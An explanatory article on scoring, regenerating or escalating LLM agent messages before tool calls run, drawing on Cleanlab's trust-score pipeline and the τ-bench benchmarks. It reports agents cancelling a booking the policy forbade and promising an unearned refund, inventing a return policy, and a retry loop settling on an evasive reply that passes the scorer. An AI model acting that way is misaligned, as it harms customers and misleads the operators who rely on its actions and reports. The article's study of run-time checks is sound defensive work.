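# Self-checking and regeneration of LLM agent messages before tool execution

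## Tool-using agents and the moment before a message takes effect

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, the model writes one message, either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The program delivers the text or runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Companies use these agents to serve customers, edit code and manage records, and a wrong message can move money or destroy data.

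Self-checking adds a step before an agent's message takes effect. A verifier (the same model, another model or ordinary program code) gives the message a trust score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the message is to be correct. If the score is below a threshold, the program has the agent's model generate a new message and keeps it only if it scores higher. The software company Cleanlab built a pipeline like this for customer-service agents. Other designs use only part of the procedure.

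### One cancellation, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loop with an airline example. Before the conversation starts, the program gives the model the airline's policy, the current time (3 p.m. on May 15, 2024) and a list of tools for looking up, booking, changing and cancelling reservations. A customer asks to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The model writes a call to `get_reservation_details` with the reservation's code as its argument. The program runs the call against the airline's database and adds the result to the conversation. The result shows a basic economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the day before.

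The model's next message is text offering to cancel and rebook, because the policy rules out changes to basic economy tickets but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The customer decides just to cancel. The model writes `cancel_reservation`, the program runs it, and the status in the database becomes "cancelled".

Before that last call, the agent had only read data and talked. The cancellation is a mutating action, meaning a tool call that changes external state. The policy allowed it for only three more hours, so the same call the next morning would have broken the policy.

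OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to models from many providers, runs a later version of these airline tasks, and one run on its *τ²-Bench* leaderboard went wrong at this point. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, looked up a basic economy booking that was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance. It cancelled the booking anyway and promised the customer a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, the same model refused. Regeneration relies on the fact that a model samples its words partly at random, so a second attempt at a message may avoid a mistake made in the first.

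### Between writing and running

A tool call is only text until the program acts on it. An ordinary agent program checks that the text has a valid format and then runs the function immediately. The format check catches few errors. In one of OpenRouter's runs, for example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, began with a well-formed call to change a booking for John Doe, a passenger who doesn't appear in the airline's data. The program can instead hold each call while a verifier checks it against the policy and the conversation, and discard a bad call before it takes effect. This requires only extra time and computing.

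A reviewer who checks a tool call after it runs can see what the call did, but has fewer ways to correct it. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, call this the state recovery problem. For example, if an agent deletes an alarm it should have updated, it can repair the damage only if the alarm's old settings are still somewhere in its context, the text that the model receives as input. As a conversation gets longer, the number of alternative paths grows exponentially, and keeping enough history to recover from any of them becomes impractical.

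Some actions are harder to undo than others. Looking up a record changes nothing. An agent can restore an overwritten address if the old one is still in the conversation, but it can't recover a deleted file that has no backup. A company that refunds the wrong customer has to ask for the money back. Rules can also make an action final even when the software could easily reverse it. In τ-bench's retail domain, an agent may exchange or return items from a delivered order only once, so an agent that exchanges the wrong item can't correct the mistake with a second exchange. Text has effects too, since the customer who read that $208 was on its way may hold the airline to it.

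One weakness of checking early is that the verifier must judge a call before its result exists. When Ta and colleagues used GPT-4o as a reviewer, it marked valid calls as incomplete because they came without results or an explanation for the user. This led to redundant rounds of review in 23% of cases. Explicitly instructing the reviewer that a bare tool call is a complete message reduced this to 8%.

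The practice of having a model revise its own work goes back to 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, with no further training. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues let an agent fail at a task, write a note on what went wrong and try again with the note in its context. An airline agent that has already cancelled a seat can't start over in this way. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that revision sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. Researchers have since revisited the question with newer models.

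### How small error rates add up

A trajectory is the sequence of messages and tool results in one task, and each message in it becomes part of the input for later messages. If the agent reads the wrong reservation in its second message, the price it quotes in the fifth and the refund it issues in the ninth may both be wrong, even though each follows sensibly from what came before.

Even without that effect, small error rates compound. Suppose that each of *n* messages is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then all of them are right with probability *p* to the power *n*. For 20 messages at 95% each,

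0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so about 36% of trajectories contain no error at all. At 99% per message the share rises to 82%, and to get nine flawless trajectories in ten the agent needs about 99.5% per message.

Real errors tend to cluster, so arithmetic that assumes they are independent underestimates the share of flawless trajectories. In the extreme case, one trajectory in twenty is wrong throughout and the rest are perfect, so 95% of messages and 95% of trajectories are correct. Clustering makes regeneration less effective, however, because a model that has made a mistake once may well make it again. In OpenRouter's runs, GPT-4o mini built a booking whose payments did not add up to the ticket price. It sent the identical call dozens of times, receiving the same error message each time, until the run hit its limit of 200 steps.

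Some errors are also recoverable. An unnecessary search does no harm, and if a tool rejects an unknown payment method, the model can try again with the right one. A trajectory can therefore contain several mistakes and still succeed, as long as none of them ends up in a mutating action.

In *SABER*, a study from Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much more mutating actions matter than non-mutating ones. Mutating actions made up only 14–18% of all steps. For each trajectory, the researchers counted how far its numbers of mutating and non-mutating actions each departed from those of a successful reference, then fitted a logistic regression of success on the two distances. On airline tasks, each additional mismatch in mutating actions cut the odds of success by 87% for GPT-5, 91% for Qwen3-Thinking and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. On retail tasks, the cuts were 65%, 55%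 and 92%. Each additional mismatch in non-mutating actions cut the odds by 1% to 19%.

That contrast arises partly because the benchmark judges success by comparing the final database with a reference, and only mutating actions can change the database. The regression therefore identifies the step where an error does its damage, which may come long after the step where the error began. It still makes sense to check before mutating actions, since that is the last point at which the program can prevent the damage.

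### Two benchmarks and their grading rules

Much of the evidence on self-checking comes from two benchmarks. One is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley, which tests single calls in the categories that matter most here. The model receives one request and a list of functions. Ta and colleagues group four categories (simple, multiple, parallel, and parallel multiple) into a "relevance suite", in which some function fits the request. In the fifth category, irrelevance, no available function fits, and the model should make no call. Only the call is graded, so the model need not say anything to a user. In the standard method, a program compares the function's name and arguments with accepted answers. Without a reviewer, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 90.9% on the relevance suite and 84.9% on irrelevance.

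τ²-bench tests whole conversations. Its predecessor τ-bench, from the customer-service company Sierra, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer from hidden instructions, and the agent has to follow a written policy. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, kept both domains and added telecom, with 114 tasks drawn from 2,285 that a program had generated. In telecom the customer has tools as well. The agent can switch on roaming from its side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone, so the agent must talk the customer through it. According to Sierra's *τ²-bench* announcement, success rates fell by up to 25 points when agents had to guide a customer instead of performing every step themselves.

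For the original retail and airline tasks, Yao and colleagues define the reward as the product of two checks, each scored 0 or 1. The final database must be identical to the one the reference actions produce, and the agent's messages must contain every required piece of information. In telecom, short test functions check the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Partial success earns no credit. In one run, GPT-4o mini correctly downgraded five reservations but scored 0 because it told the customer the saving was $14,965 instead of $23,553.

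These rules leave gaps that matter for anyone testing a verifier. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass after processing a return without the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. OpenRouter points to a bias in the other direction: where the right outcome is a refusal, an agent that does nothing at all passes. A pipeline that blocks too much would look good on those tasks. Implementations differ as well. OpenRouter uses no judge model, while Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version in a public collection of evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute, has a model grade some of the airline goals. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of retail conversations, 12% of them critical to the conversation's course or outcome

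 (a share of all conversations, like the 40%), against 16% and 6% in telecom.

Because agents vary from run to run, one success proves little. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

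where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With three successes in four runs, pass^1 is 3/4, pass^2 is 3/6 and pass^4 is 0. Pass^1 is simply the average success rate. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can run tests and pick the winner but not an airline that gets one attempt per customer.

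In GPT-4o's 2024 retail results, for example, pass^1 was about 61% and pass^8 about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, the probability of eight successes in a row would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The observed rate was much higher because the model was reliable on some tasks and failed often on others.

### Faults in the airline tasks

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in grading or specification. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists these faults as answer keys with wrong passenger details, answer keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous instructions, and requests that refer to past dates. The best accuracy among the 13 agents on the leaderboard is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 without known faults.

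Cuadron and colleagues audited the same benchmark and estimated that its inconsistencies capped scores at about 70% for airline tasks and about 92% for retail tasks. In one airline task, the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted neither. An agent that followed the policy would fail this task, and a verifier that correctly blocked the certificate would lower the agent's score.

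τ²-bench did not correct these faults when it came out in June 2025. Cuadron and colleagues report that it left the airline and retail domains as they were, and Sierra's announcement describes repairs to the simulated customers in those domains but none to the answer keys. The corrections arrived with Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which Barres dates to March 18, 2026. Sierra revised airline, retail and telecom tasks, drawing many of the changes from an Amazon audit, and Sierra's *τ-Bench* code page counts more than 75 fixes. An airline score from before that date rests on the faulty tasks unless its authors used a corrected set.

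### Where current models stand

On OpenRouter's airline leaderboard of November 20, 2026, the top score is 80.0%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model about a year old. The first 49 entries are within six points of one another, and many vary by two or three points between runs, so the order at the top means little. OpenRouter seems to use corrected tasks, since its data service labels the benchmark "verified" and the scores exceed the 70% ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues estimated for the original tasks. Its description of the method does not make this clear.

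Telecom leaves almost no room for improvement. In June 2025, Barres and colleagues reported a pass^1 of 34% for GPT-4.1 and 49% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, which collects scores that developers report, now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. For retail, Inspect Evals measured 82.5% with GPT-5, a model from August 2025. The banking domain that Sierra added in τ³-Bench was much harder at its release, when GPT-5.2, the best model Sierra tested, solved about 25% of the tasks.

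Small test sets also make it hard to distinguish a small gain from luck. GPT-5 scored 58.0%, with a standard error of 7.1 points, when Inspect Evals ran it once on each of the 50 airline tasks. If a pipeline adds three or four points to such a score, its designers need repeated runs with and without the check before they can conclude that it helped.

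## How the score, regenerate and compare loop works

Cleanlab described its pipeline and a test on τ²-bench in December 2025. In *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, Huang and Mueller (2025) scored every message an agent wrote and tried two responses to a low score. One was to have the agent's model write the message again, which they call automated message revision, and the other was to transfer the customer to a human employee.

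### Revision, step by step

1. The program sends the agent's model its input (the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far) and receives a message, *m*.
2. Before running any tool or showing the customer anything, the program sends *m* to the scorer, which returns a trust score *s* and an explanation of any doubts.
3. If *s* reaches the threshold, the program accepts *m* and goes to step 7.
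4. If *s* is below the threshold, the program takes the same input and adds a statement that contains *m*, a warning that the scorer found it untrustworthy, and the explanation. It calls the agent's model again and receives a new message, *m′*.
5. The scorer gives *m′* a score, *s′*.
6. If *s′* is higher than *s*, *m′* replaces *m*. Otherwise the program keeps *m*.
7. The program runs the tool calls or delivers the text, and the agent continues.

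The scorer is Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which uses its own language model to estimate how uncertain a message is. It scores both text and tool calls. In one conversation reported by Huang and Mueller, for example, the agent ran the same tool twice for no reason, and TLM gave the second call a low score.

The threshold matters only in step 3. Step 6 compares the two messages with each other, so one of them still goes ahead even if both score below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a call to cancel a reservation scores 0.20. If the model's second attempt is the same call with a slightly better explanation and scores 0.30, the program runs the second call. If the second attempt is identical and also scores 0.20, the program runs the first. The customer loses the booking in both cases.

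Revision only chooses between two messages, so it cannot stop an agent from acting. The message with the higher score is not necessarily better. An operator who wants to prevent certain actions has to add a step that blocks them or hands the decision to a person.

The statement in step 4 also helps make the second attempt differ from the first. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, defaults to 0 in τ²-bench, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026). At 0, a model picks the most likely word every time, so the same input tends to produce the same message. Huang and Mueller kept the benchmark's defaults, so for any model that uses the temperature setting, the new message can differ only because the input has changed.

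### What falls below a threshold

Cleanlab's *Scoring the trustworthiness of Tool Calls*, a tutorial, contains nine scored messages from a customer-service agent that runs on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Six of them give an idea of the range:

| Customer's request | Agent's message | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether order TC-12345 has shipped | Look up order TC-12345 | 1.000 |
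| A call about a warranty, tomorrow morning | Schedule a callback at 9:00 | 0.883 |
| What is on offer today | Search the products for "offer" | 0.733 |
| The return policy | Text describing a 30-day policy | 0.567 |
| To speak with someone right away | Schedule a callback at 09:00 | 0.433 |
| The status of an order, with an email address as the ID | Look up the email address as an order number | 0.133 |

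At the tutorial's sample threshold of 0.75, the last four would be regenerated, and three of them should be. The email address is not an order number, the impatient customer should have gone straight to a person, and the agent made up the return policy, since its instructions don't include one.

The product search is a more doubtful case. TLM's explanation describes it as the best option with the available tools, yet its score of 0.733 would still trigger a rewrite. The warranty callback passes easily even though the call includes only a time and omits "tomorrow". These are single-turn toy requests, and the scorer has far more text to read in τ²-bench conversations.

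### A version without the comparison

The code in Cleanlab's *Improving LangGraph prebuilt Agents via Trustworthiness Scoring*, a tutorial for users of an agent-building library, leaves out step 6. If a message scores below 0.8, the program cancels the message's tool calls, adds the reason to the conversation and calls the model again. It then scores the new message and repeats the process if that score is also below 0.8. The code never compares the old and new scores, and it sets no limit of its own on the number of attempts.

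One run in the tutorial shows what can go wrong. A user asks for information about the chipmaker AMD in 2022, and a dummy tool returns revenue of $100. The agent's first message repeats the figure, and TLM scores it low because a company of that size earns billions. The second message adds a warning that the figure seems far too low. It also gets a low score, with only the explanation that the response could not be verified. The third message asks the user for a more specific question, and it passes.

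Cleanlab says of the run that the agent will tell the user the figure is untrustworthy. The second message did so, but the user receives the third, which doesn't mention revenue. A message that makes no claims contains little for a scorer to mark down, so a loop that continues until something passes can end with an evasive message. Under Huang and Mueller's rule, the program would have stopped after the second message and delivered whichever of the first two scored higher.

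### Handing the case to a person

In the escalation branch, the program hands the conversation to a human employee as soon as any message scores below the threshold, without letting the agent try again. An agent can also ask for help itself. For example, the τ²-bench airline policy includes a tool for transferring customers to a person. Huang and Mueller prefer an outside score because they think language models are bad at detecting when they need help.

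The failure rate covers only the conversations that the program does not escalate. τ²-bench simulates the customer but not a human employee, so there is no outcome to grade after a handover. Counting handovers as failures would penalise the pipeline for escalating as designed, while counting them as successes would give a perfect score to a program that escalated everything.

Leaving escalated conversations out of the failure rate can hide a drop in the number of customers the agent helps. Suppose an agent would fail 20 of 100 conversations, and the program escalates 30, of which 13 would have failed. The agent finishes the other 70 and fails 7 of them, so its failure rate drops from 20% to 10%. But it now serves 63 customers successfully instead of 80, and employees have 30 extra cases, 17 of which the agent would have handled correctly. The failure rate therefore means little without the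 share of cases escalated. Huang and Mueller acknowledge that the agent has not helped the customer in an escalated case, so they turn to revision.

If the program had escalated 30 conversations at random, the failure rate would have stayed at about 20% on average. A drop therefore suggests that the scores carry some information about failure. They may carry less than the drop implies, however. One low score is enough to trigger a handover, so long conversations are more likely to end in one. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of correct messages, independently, the program escalates about a third of flawless 20-message conversations:

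1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

Long conversations probably fail more often because they give the agent more chances to go wrong. They also contain more messages that could be flagged, so even a scorer that flagged messages at random would probably remove some of the harder tasks and lower the failure rate among the rest. A fair test would compare TLM with a rule that escalates the same number of conversations based only on length, but Huang and Mueller describe no such comparison.

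For this branch, the paper also reports that lower thresholds reduced the failure rate more, "as expected". This is puzzling, because under the paper's own rule a lower threshold escalates fewer conversations. Every conversation with a message below 0.6 also has a message below 0.8, so for the same set of recorded conversations, a threshold of 0.8 removes everything that 0.6 removes and possibly more.

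The lower threshold could leave a lower failure rate only if conversations whose lowest score fell between 0.6 and 0.8 failed less often than those that stayed above 0.8 throughout. The scorer would then be ranking conversations in that range backwards, which would be unexpected in a working scorer. Most likely, "lower" is a mistake for "higher" or was meant to describe a stricter cut-off.

### Three rewritten messages

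Huang and Mueller illustrate revision with three shop conversations. In each, the original agent failed the task, but a copy of it with revision switched on succeeded.

In the first example, a customer wanted to change an order, and the agent had found all the customer's orders. It wrote one message with a `get_order_details` call for each order, although its instructions allow only one tool call at a time. TLM gave the message a low score, and the rewritten message contained only the first call, which happened to lead to the right order.

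The agent broke a rule, but that alone probably didn't cause the failure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) points out that τ²-bench grades the outcome, not the procedure. It describes an airline run that earned the full reward of 1.0 but scored only 85 out of 100 on AgentPex, a tool that also checks procedure, in part because the agent never verified that its changes had gone through. Looking up several orders at once changes nothing in the database, so the error that made the original run fail must have come later. Perhaps the agent confused the orders, but Huang and Mueller do not trace the cause.

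The second customer wanted to return a digital camera and had given a name, ZIP code and order number. After finding the customer's ID and the order, the agent tried to fetch the customer's personal details. TLM gave this call a low score, and in the rewritten message the agent instead asked what the customer wanted to do with the order. Huang and Mueller call the lookup unnecessary because the next step depended on the customer's answer.

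An extra lookup does little harm, and the verifier for a similar customer-service agent in *The Verifier Tax* (2026) is instructed to approve any tool that searches for identifying data. It must reject any tool that updates the database if the agent has not yet confirmed who the customer is. These instructions focus the checking on actions that change data. TLM has no such rule built in and may flag a harmless step as readily as a dangerous one.

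The third example is the most persuasive. A customer wanted to exchange an item for a wool overcoat or a peacoat, but the agent began to look up a fleece jacket. After that message received a low score, the agent rewrote it and told the customer that the shop had no coats but did have some fleece jackets. Without the rewrite, the agent might have exchanged the item for something the customer never asked for, and the shop's policy allows only one exchange per delivered order.

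All three rejected messages were lookups. If revision rescued these tasks, it did so by changing the course of the conversation before the mutating action that decided the grade. That is a reason to check more than the final call, but it also makes it harder to establish that revision caused the success.

The pairs of runs are not conclusive, because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. If an agent solves a task half the time, one pair in four will be a failure followed by a success even without any intervention. Anyone who picks examples afterwards will therefore find some in which the intervention appears to have turned a failure into a success.

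### The test on τ²-bench

In the main experiment, GPT-5 powered the agent, GPT-4.1 played the customer and GPT-4.1-mini did the scoring inside TLM. Huang and Mueller tested all three domains and reported only pass^1. They chose a small scorer, weaker than the agent's model, to keep delay and cost down, and they state that TLM detects errors more precisely with a stronger model.

They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, so that the same model wrote the messages and supplied the scores. But they also replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini as the simulated customer, and they note that both sides became more prone to mistakes. In *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, Sierra explains that error-prone simulated customers make it hard to tell an agent's mistakes from noise in the simulation. Its audit found, for example, that some customers ended the conversation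 too early, which no check on the agent's messages can fix. Because the agent and the customer changed together, comparing the two experiments can't show how revision depends on the strength of the agent.

Huang and Mueller report that, with GPT-5, escalation lowered the failure rate and revision raised the success rate in each of the airline, retail and telecom domains. They chart the results for each domain and link to code for reproducing them. The only figure they give in the text for the size of the effect is that trust scoring with these two fallbacks cuts failure rates by "up to 50%".

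### Reading "up to 50%"

Huang and Mueller don't specify which branch, domain or model the 50% refers to. The branch matters because if revision halved the failures, the agent served more customers, whereas if escalation did, it may have served fewer, as in the example with 100 conversations. Their wording gives a weak hint, since they use "failure rate" when discussing escalation and "success rate" when discussing revision.

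Known faults in the benchmark make it unlikely that revision halved GPT-5's airline failures. That would have required raising its success rate from the 58% that Inspect Evals measured to 79%, well above the 70% ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues estimated, and the study predates Sierra's corrections. Under that ceiling, revision could have halved the airline failures only if the unmodified agent's success rate had been 40% or lower. In retail, where GPT-5 scored 82.5%, halving the failures would give about 91%, just under the estimated ceiling of 92%. This limit doesn't apply to escalation, which can remove faulty tasks from the count.

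*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example of such a fault. A τ²-bench customer cancelled two reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made every expected tool call, left the database in the correct state and answered that the remaining flights cost $402 and $306, or $708 in total. The grader failed it because the answer did not contain "1628". A perfect verifier would have approved the agent's message, but the task would still have counted as a failure, and a rewrite could have passed only by including the wrong number.

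The effect also depends on few tasks. Based on the Inspect Evals scores, GPT-5 fails about 21 of the 50 airline tasks and 20 of the 114 retail tasks, so halving the failures would add about ten successes in either domain. With one run per task, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of up to about five tasks. Ten extra successes would be about two standard deviations from no effect, which is fair evidence for a single comparison chosen in advance.

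But the "up to 50%" figure is the largest of many comparisons. The GPT-5 experiment alone has nine, because it tests two escalation thresholds and one revision pipeline in each of three domains. The repeat adds at least six more. The largest of 15 or more noisy estimates will usually overstate the true effect, so the typical benefit was probably smaller than 50%, perhaps much smaller. The reported improvement in every domain is better evidence that the pipeline has some effect, because it doesn't depend on one favourable result.

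Even if the gain were reliable, we wouldn't know which part of the loop produced it. Huang and Mueller compare the full pipeline with the unmodified agent. They don't describe versions that rewrite randomly chosen messages, withhold the explanation, or accept every rewrite. The improvement could come from the scorer's choice of messages, the advice in its explanations, the comparison in step 6, or just the extra computing used in a second attempt.

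### Outside tests and newer models

Cleanlab sold TLM, and the study ends with an invitation to try it. Mueller was one of the company's three founders. The people who designed the test, chose the comparisons and wrote the summary therefore had a product to sell, though this doesn't make the results wrong. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, announced on January 28, 2026 that Cleanlab had been acquired by Handshake, which runs a career network and supplies data for training AI models, and that the company would now focus on producing such data.

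Others can check the work using the public version of TLM. Cleanlab opened its repository two weeks after the study, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Cleanlab's *Quickstart* lists the default model as GPT-4.1-mini, which also did the scoring in the study. No independent repeat seems to have appeared. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking real-time trust scoring across five AI Agent architectures*, also comes from Cleanlab and measures how many wrong responses get through when the program acts on low-scoring ones.

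Several research groups have tested parts of this idea on the same family of benchmarks. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* reports a small pilot on τ²-bench's retail and telecom tasks, with GPT-4.1 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 as agents. The pilot used three measures of confidence, two calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its words and one stated by the model itself, and averaged each over the whole trajectory. Such an average can help predict whether a finished conversation succeeded, but it comes too late to hold back a bad message and can hide one very uncertain call among many routine ones. The pilot ran each task only once.

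*CAST* (2026) comes closer to the loop itself. It trains two 8-billion-parameter models, an agent and a critic that judges whether each proposed action is correct, answering yes or no. In its worked example, a τ-bench retail task about exchanging a camera, an untrained Qwen3-8B agent failed all four attempts and the trained agent succeeded in all four. The trained agent held off the irreversible exchange until it had checked the camera's maximum zoom, obtained the customer's explicit confirmation and learned which payment method to use. The critic caught an attempt to make the exchange too early and explained how to correct it. However, the trained agent's four successes came without the critic, so they show the value of training but don't measure how much a run-time check would add.

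Newer models fail fewer of these tasks, so any check has fewer errors to catch. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% for that model, or about five failures on the 26 airline tasks without known faults. Halving that number would mean fixing only two or three tasks. In telecom, the top scores already amount to only about one failure in 114 tasks. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a university database of evaluations, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Sierra's newer banking tasks, which were much harder at their release, would be better for a repeat test.

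## How a message gets its trust score

Regeneration can only fix messages that the scorer flags. The scorer computes a trust score from the message and the text the agent's model received, before anyone knows the outcome. The three main methods are to read the probabilities of the message's words, to have a model generate the message again several times and compare the results, and to ask a model whether the message is right.

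Researchers judge such scores on ranking and calibration. They usually measure ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration means that scores match success rates, so about 80% of all the messages that score 0.8 should be right. A score can meet one standard and fail the other. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a scorer that always returns the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless. Halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Ranking matters more for a pipeline with a threshold, because an operator can move the threshold to suit the scale but can't repair a bad ranking.

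### Token probabilities

A language model writes a message one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible token. Suppose a message has *L* tokens and *p*ⱼ is the probability of the *j*th token given everything before it. The sequence probability is the chance of the model writing exactly this message:

SP = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L.

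Each additional token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long messages score low whatever they contain. The length-normalised form corrects for this by taking the *L*th root, SP^(1/*L*), which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Entropy also takes account of the tokens the model did not choose. At each position, the program takes the *K* most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities *q*ₖ to add up to 1, and computes

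*H* = −Σ *q*ₖ log *q*ₖ.

The entropy *H* is 0 if one token has all the probability and log *K* if all *K* tokens are equally likely. The program converts *H* to a confidence, 1 − *H*/log *K*, and averages that confidence over the message.

Suppose a call to cancel a reservation has 20 tokens. The model gives 19 of them a probability of 0.99, but it gives only 0.5 to one token in the reservation code, because the customer has two bookings with similar codes. The sequence probability is 0.41 and the length-normalised form is 0.96. A harmless 100-token reply with a probability of 0.99 on every token has a sequence probability of 0.37, which ranks it below the doubtful call. The length-normalised form gets the order right, but only by 0.99 to 0.96. Averaging the entropy has the same drawback, because the confidence at the doubtful token might be 0.57 but the other 19 tokens outweigh it. Using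 the lowest value would expose the doubtful token, but it would also flag a reply that could equally well have begun with "Sure" or "Certainly".

That last problem is less serious for tool calls than for text. There are many ways to tell a customer that a flight is full, and the model's probability is spread over all of them, but there are few valid ways to write the same function call.

Token probabilities require no extra model calls, but the provider has to supply them. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, they are not consistently available for most of the frontier models tested on hard agent benchmarks. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, found that the usual tool-calling interfaces did not expose comparable token probabilities for tool calls across the models they tested, so they had their agents write each call as ordinary text, which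 is not how most deployed agents work.

### Agreement among repeated attempts

A program can sample several new outputs from any model it can call, using a temperature above 0 so that they vary, and compare them with the original message. The outputs should mostly agree if the conversation and the policy determine the next step, and differ widely if the model is guessing.

The program can count exact matches for multiple-choice answers, but sentences can differ in wording or detail without disagreeing. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) therefore counts contradictions. It detects them with a natural language inference model, a small model that classifies a pair of statements as implying each other, contradicting each other or neither.

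Agreement between attempts can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. When GPT-4o mini sent the same faulty booking dozens of times, its attempts agreed perfectly. To measure how common this is, Bouchard and Chauhan had a judge model compare pairs of runs of the same τ²-bench task. The judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs had succeeded and 40% of pairs where both had failed. Agreement is informative because failures vary more than successes, but many failures still repeat.

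### Asking a model to rate the message

A program can also show a model the conversation and the message and ask whether the message is right. In P(True), the model answers "True" or "False", and the score is the probability it gave to the token "True". This needs token probabilities, but only for a one-word answer. In the stated-confidence version, the model gives a yes-or-no verdict and a probability that the verdict is correct. A "no" with a probability of 0.8 becomes a score of 0.2. This version works with any model and takes one extra call.

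The wording of the question affects the score. When Chen and Mueller asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models nearly always answered above 90, so the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. Models may also be lenient towards their own work, whatever the wording.

Combining the model's rating of its answer with the agreement between repeated attempts can catch some errors that either signal would miss alone. A model may produce the same nonsensical answer on every attempt but give it a low rating when it rereads it. It may also give a high rating to an answer with an invented order number but produce a different number on each attempt, which lowers the agreement.

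### The scorer from Cleanlab's researchers

Chen and Mueller, both at Cleanlab when they wrote the paper, called their combination BSDetector. It works on any question and answer:

1. The model writes the original answer at temperature 0.
2. The program sends the question five more times at temperature 1.0, now with an instruction to reason step by step before answering.
3. For each new answer *i*, it computes a similarity to the original, *o*ᵢ = 0.8*s*ᵢ + 0.2*r*ᵢ. Here *s*ᵢ is 1 minus the probability of a contradiction according to the inference model, averaged over both orders of the pair, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise.
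4. The average of the five similarities is the observed consistency, *O*.
5. The program asks the model whether the original answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, and then asks again whether it is really sure. The replies count as 1, 0 and 0.5, and their average is the self-reflection score, *S*.
6. The final score is

*C* = 0.7*O* + 0.3*S*.

Consistency therefore counts for more than twice as much as the model's self-reflection. The paper says the 0.7 weight should be larger the more one trusts self-reflection, but its formula applies that weight to consistency.

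Chen and Mueller tested the score on question answering with two OpenAI models of the time, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the AUROC was 0.95 and 0.93 on two sets of school mathematics problems, 0.82 on trivia and 0.77 on commonsense questions. Self-reflection alone reached 0.83 and 0.84 on the mathematics sets but only 0.66 on trivia and 0.51 on commonsense questions, which is close to chance. The researchers also had the model produce five answers and kept the one with the highest score, a forerunner of the comparison in Cleanlab's revision loop. This raised accuracy from 47% to 69% on one of the mathematics sets but by only half a percentage point on commonsense questions.

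Part of the success on mathematics came from the instruction to reason in step 2. Without it, the AUROC on the first mathematics set fell from 0.95 to 0.84. The original answer was generated without that instruction, so the scorer was comparing a quick answer with five more careful ones, and when they disagreed, the careful ones were often right. Current agents usually run on models that already reason before they write, so resampling may reveal less, though the paper is too old to have tested this.

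TLM also uses repeated attempts and self-reflection. Its default settings include eight repeated attempts, but Cleanlab doesn't state how it weights the two methods. A cheaper setting skips the repeated attempts and uses only a short self-reflection. Cleanlab's *Advanced Usage* warns that the scale of the scores can differ between quality settings, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit another.

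In an example from the same guide, the two ingredients seem to conflict. When asked for a novel's ISBN, TLM generated a number and an explanation that the number was wrong and should score close to zero, but the final score was 0.41. A weighted sum would give a score like this if the repeated attempts had agreed fairly well with the answer.

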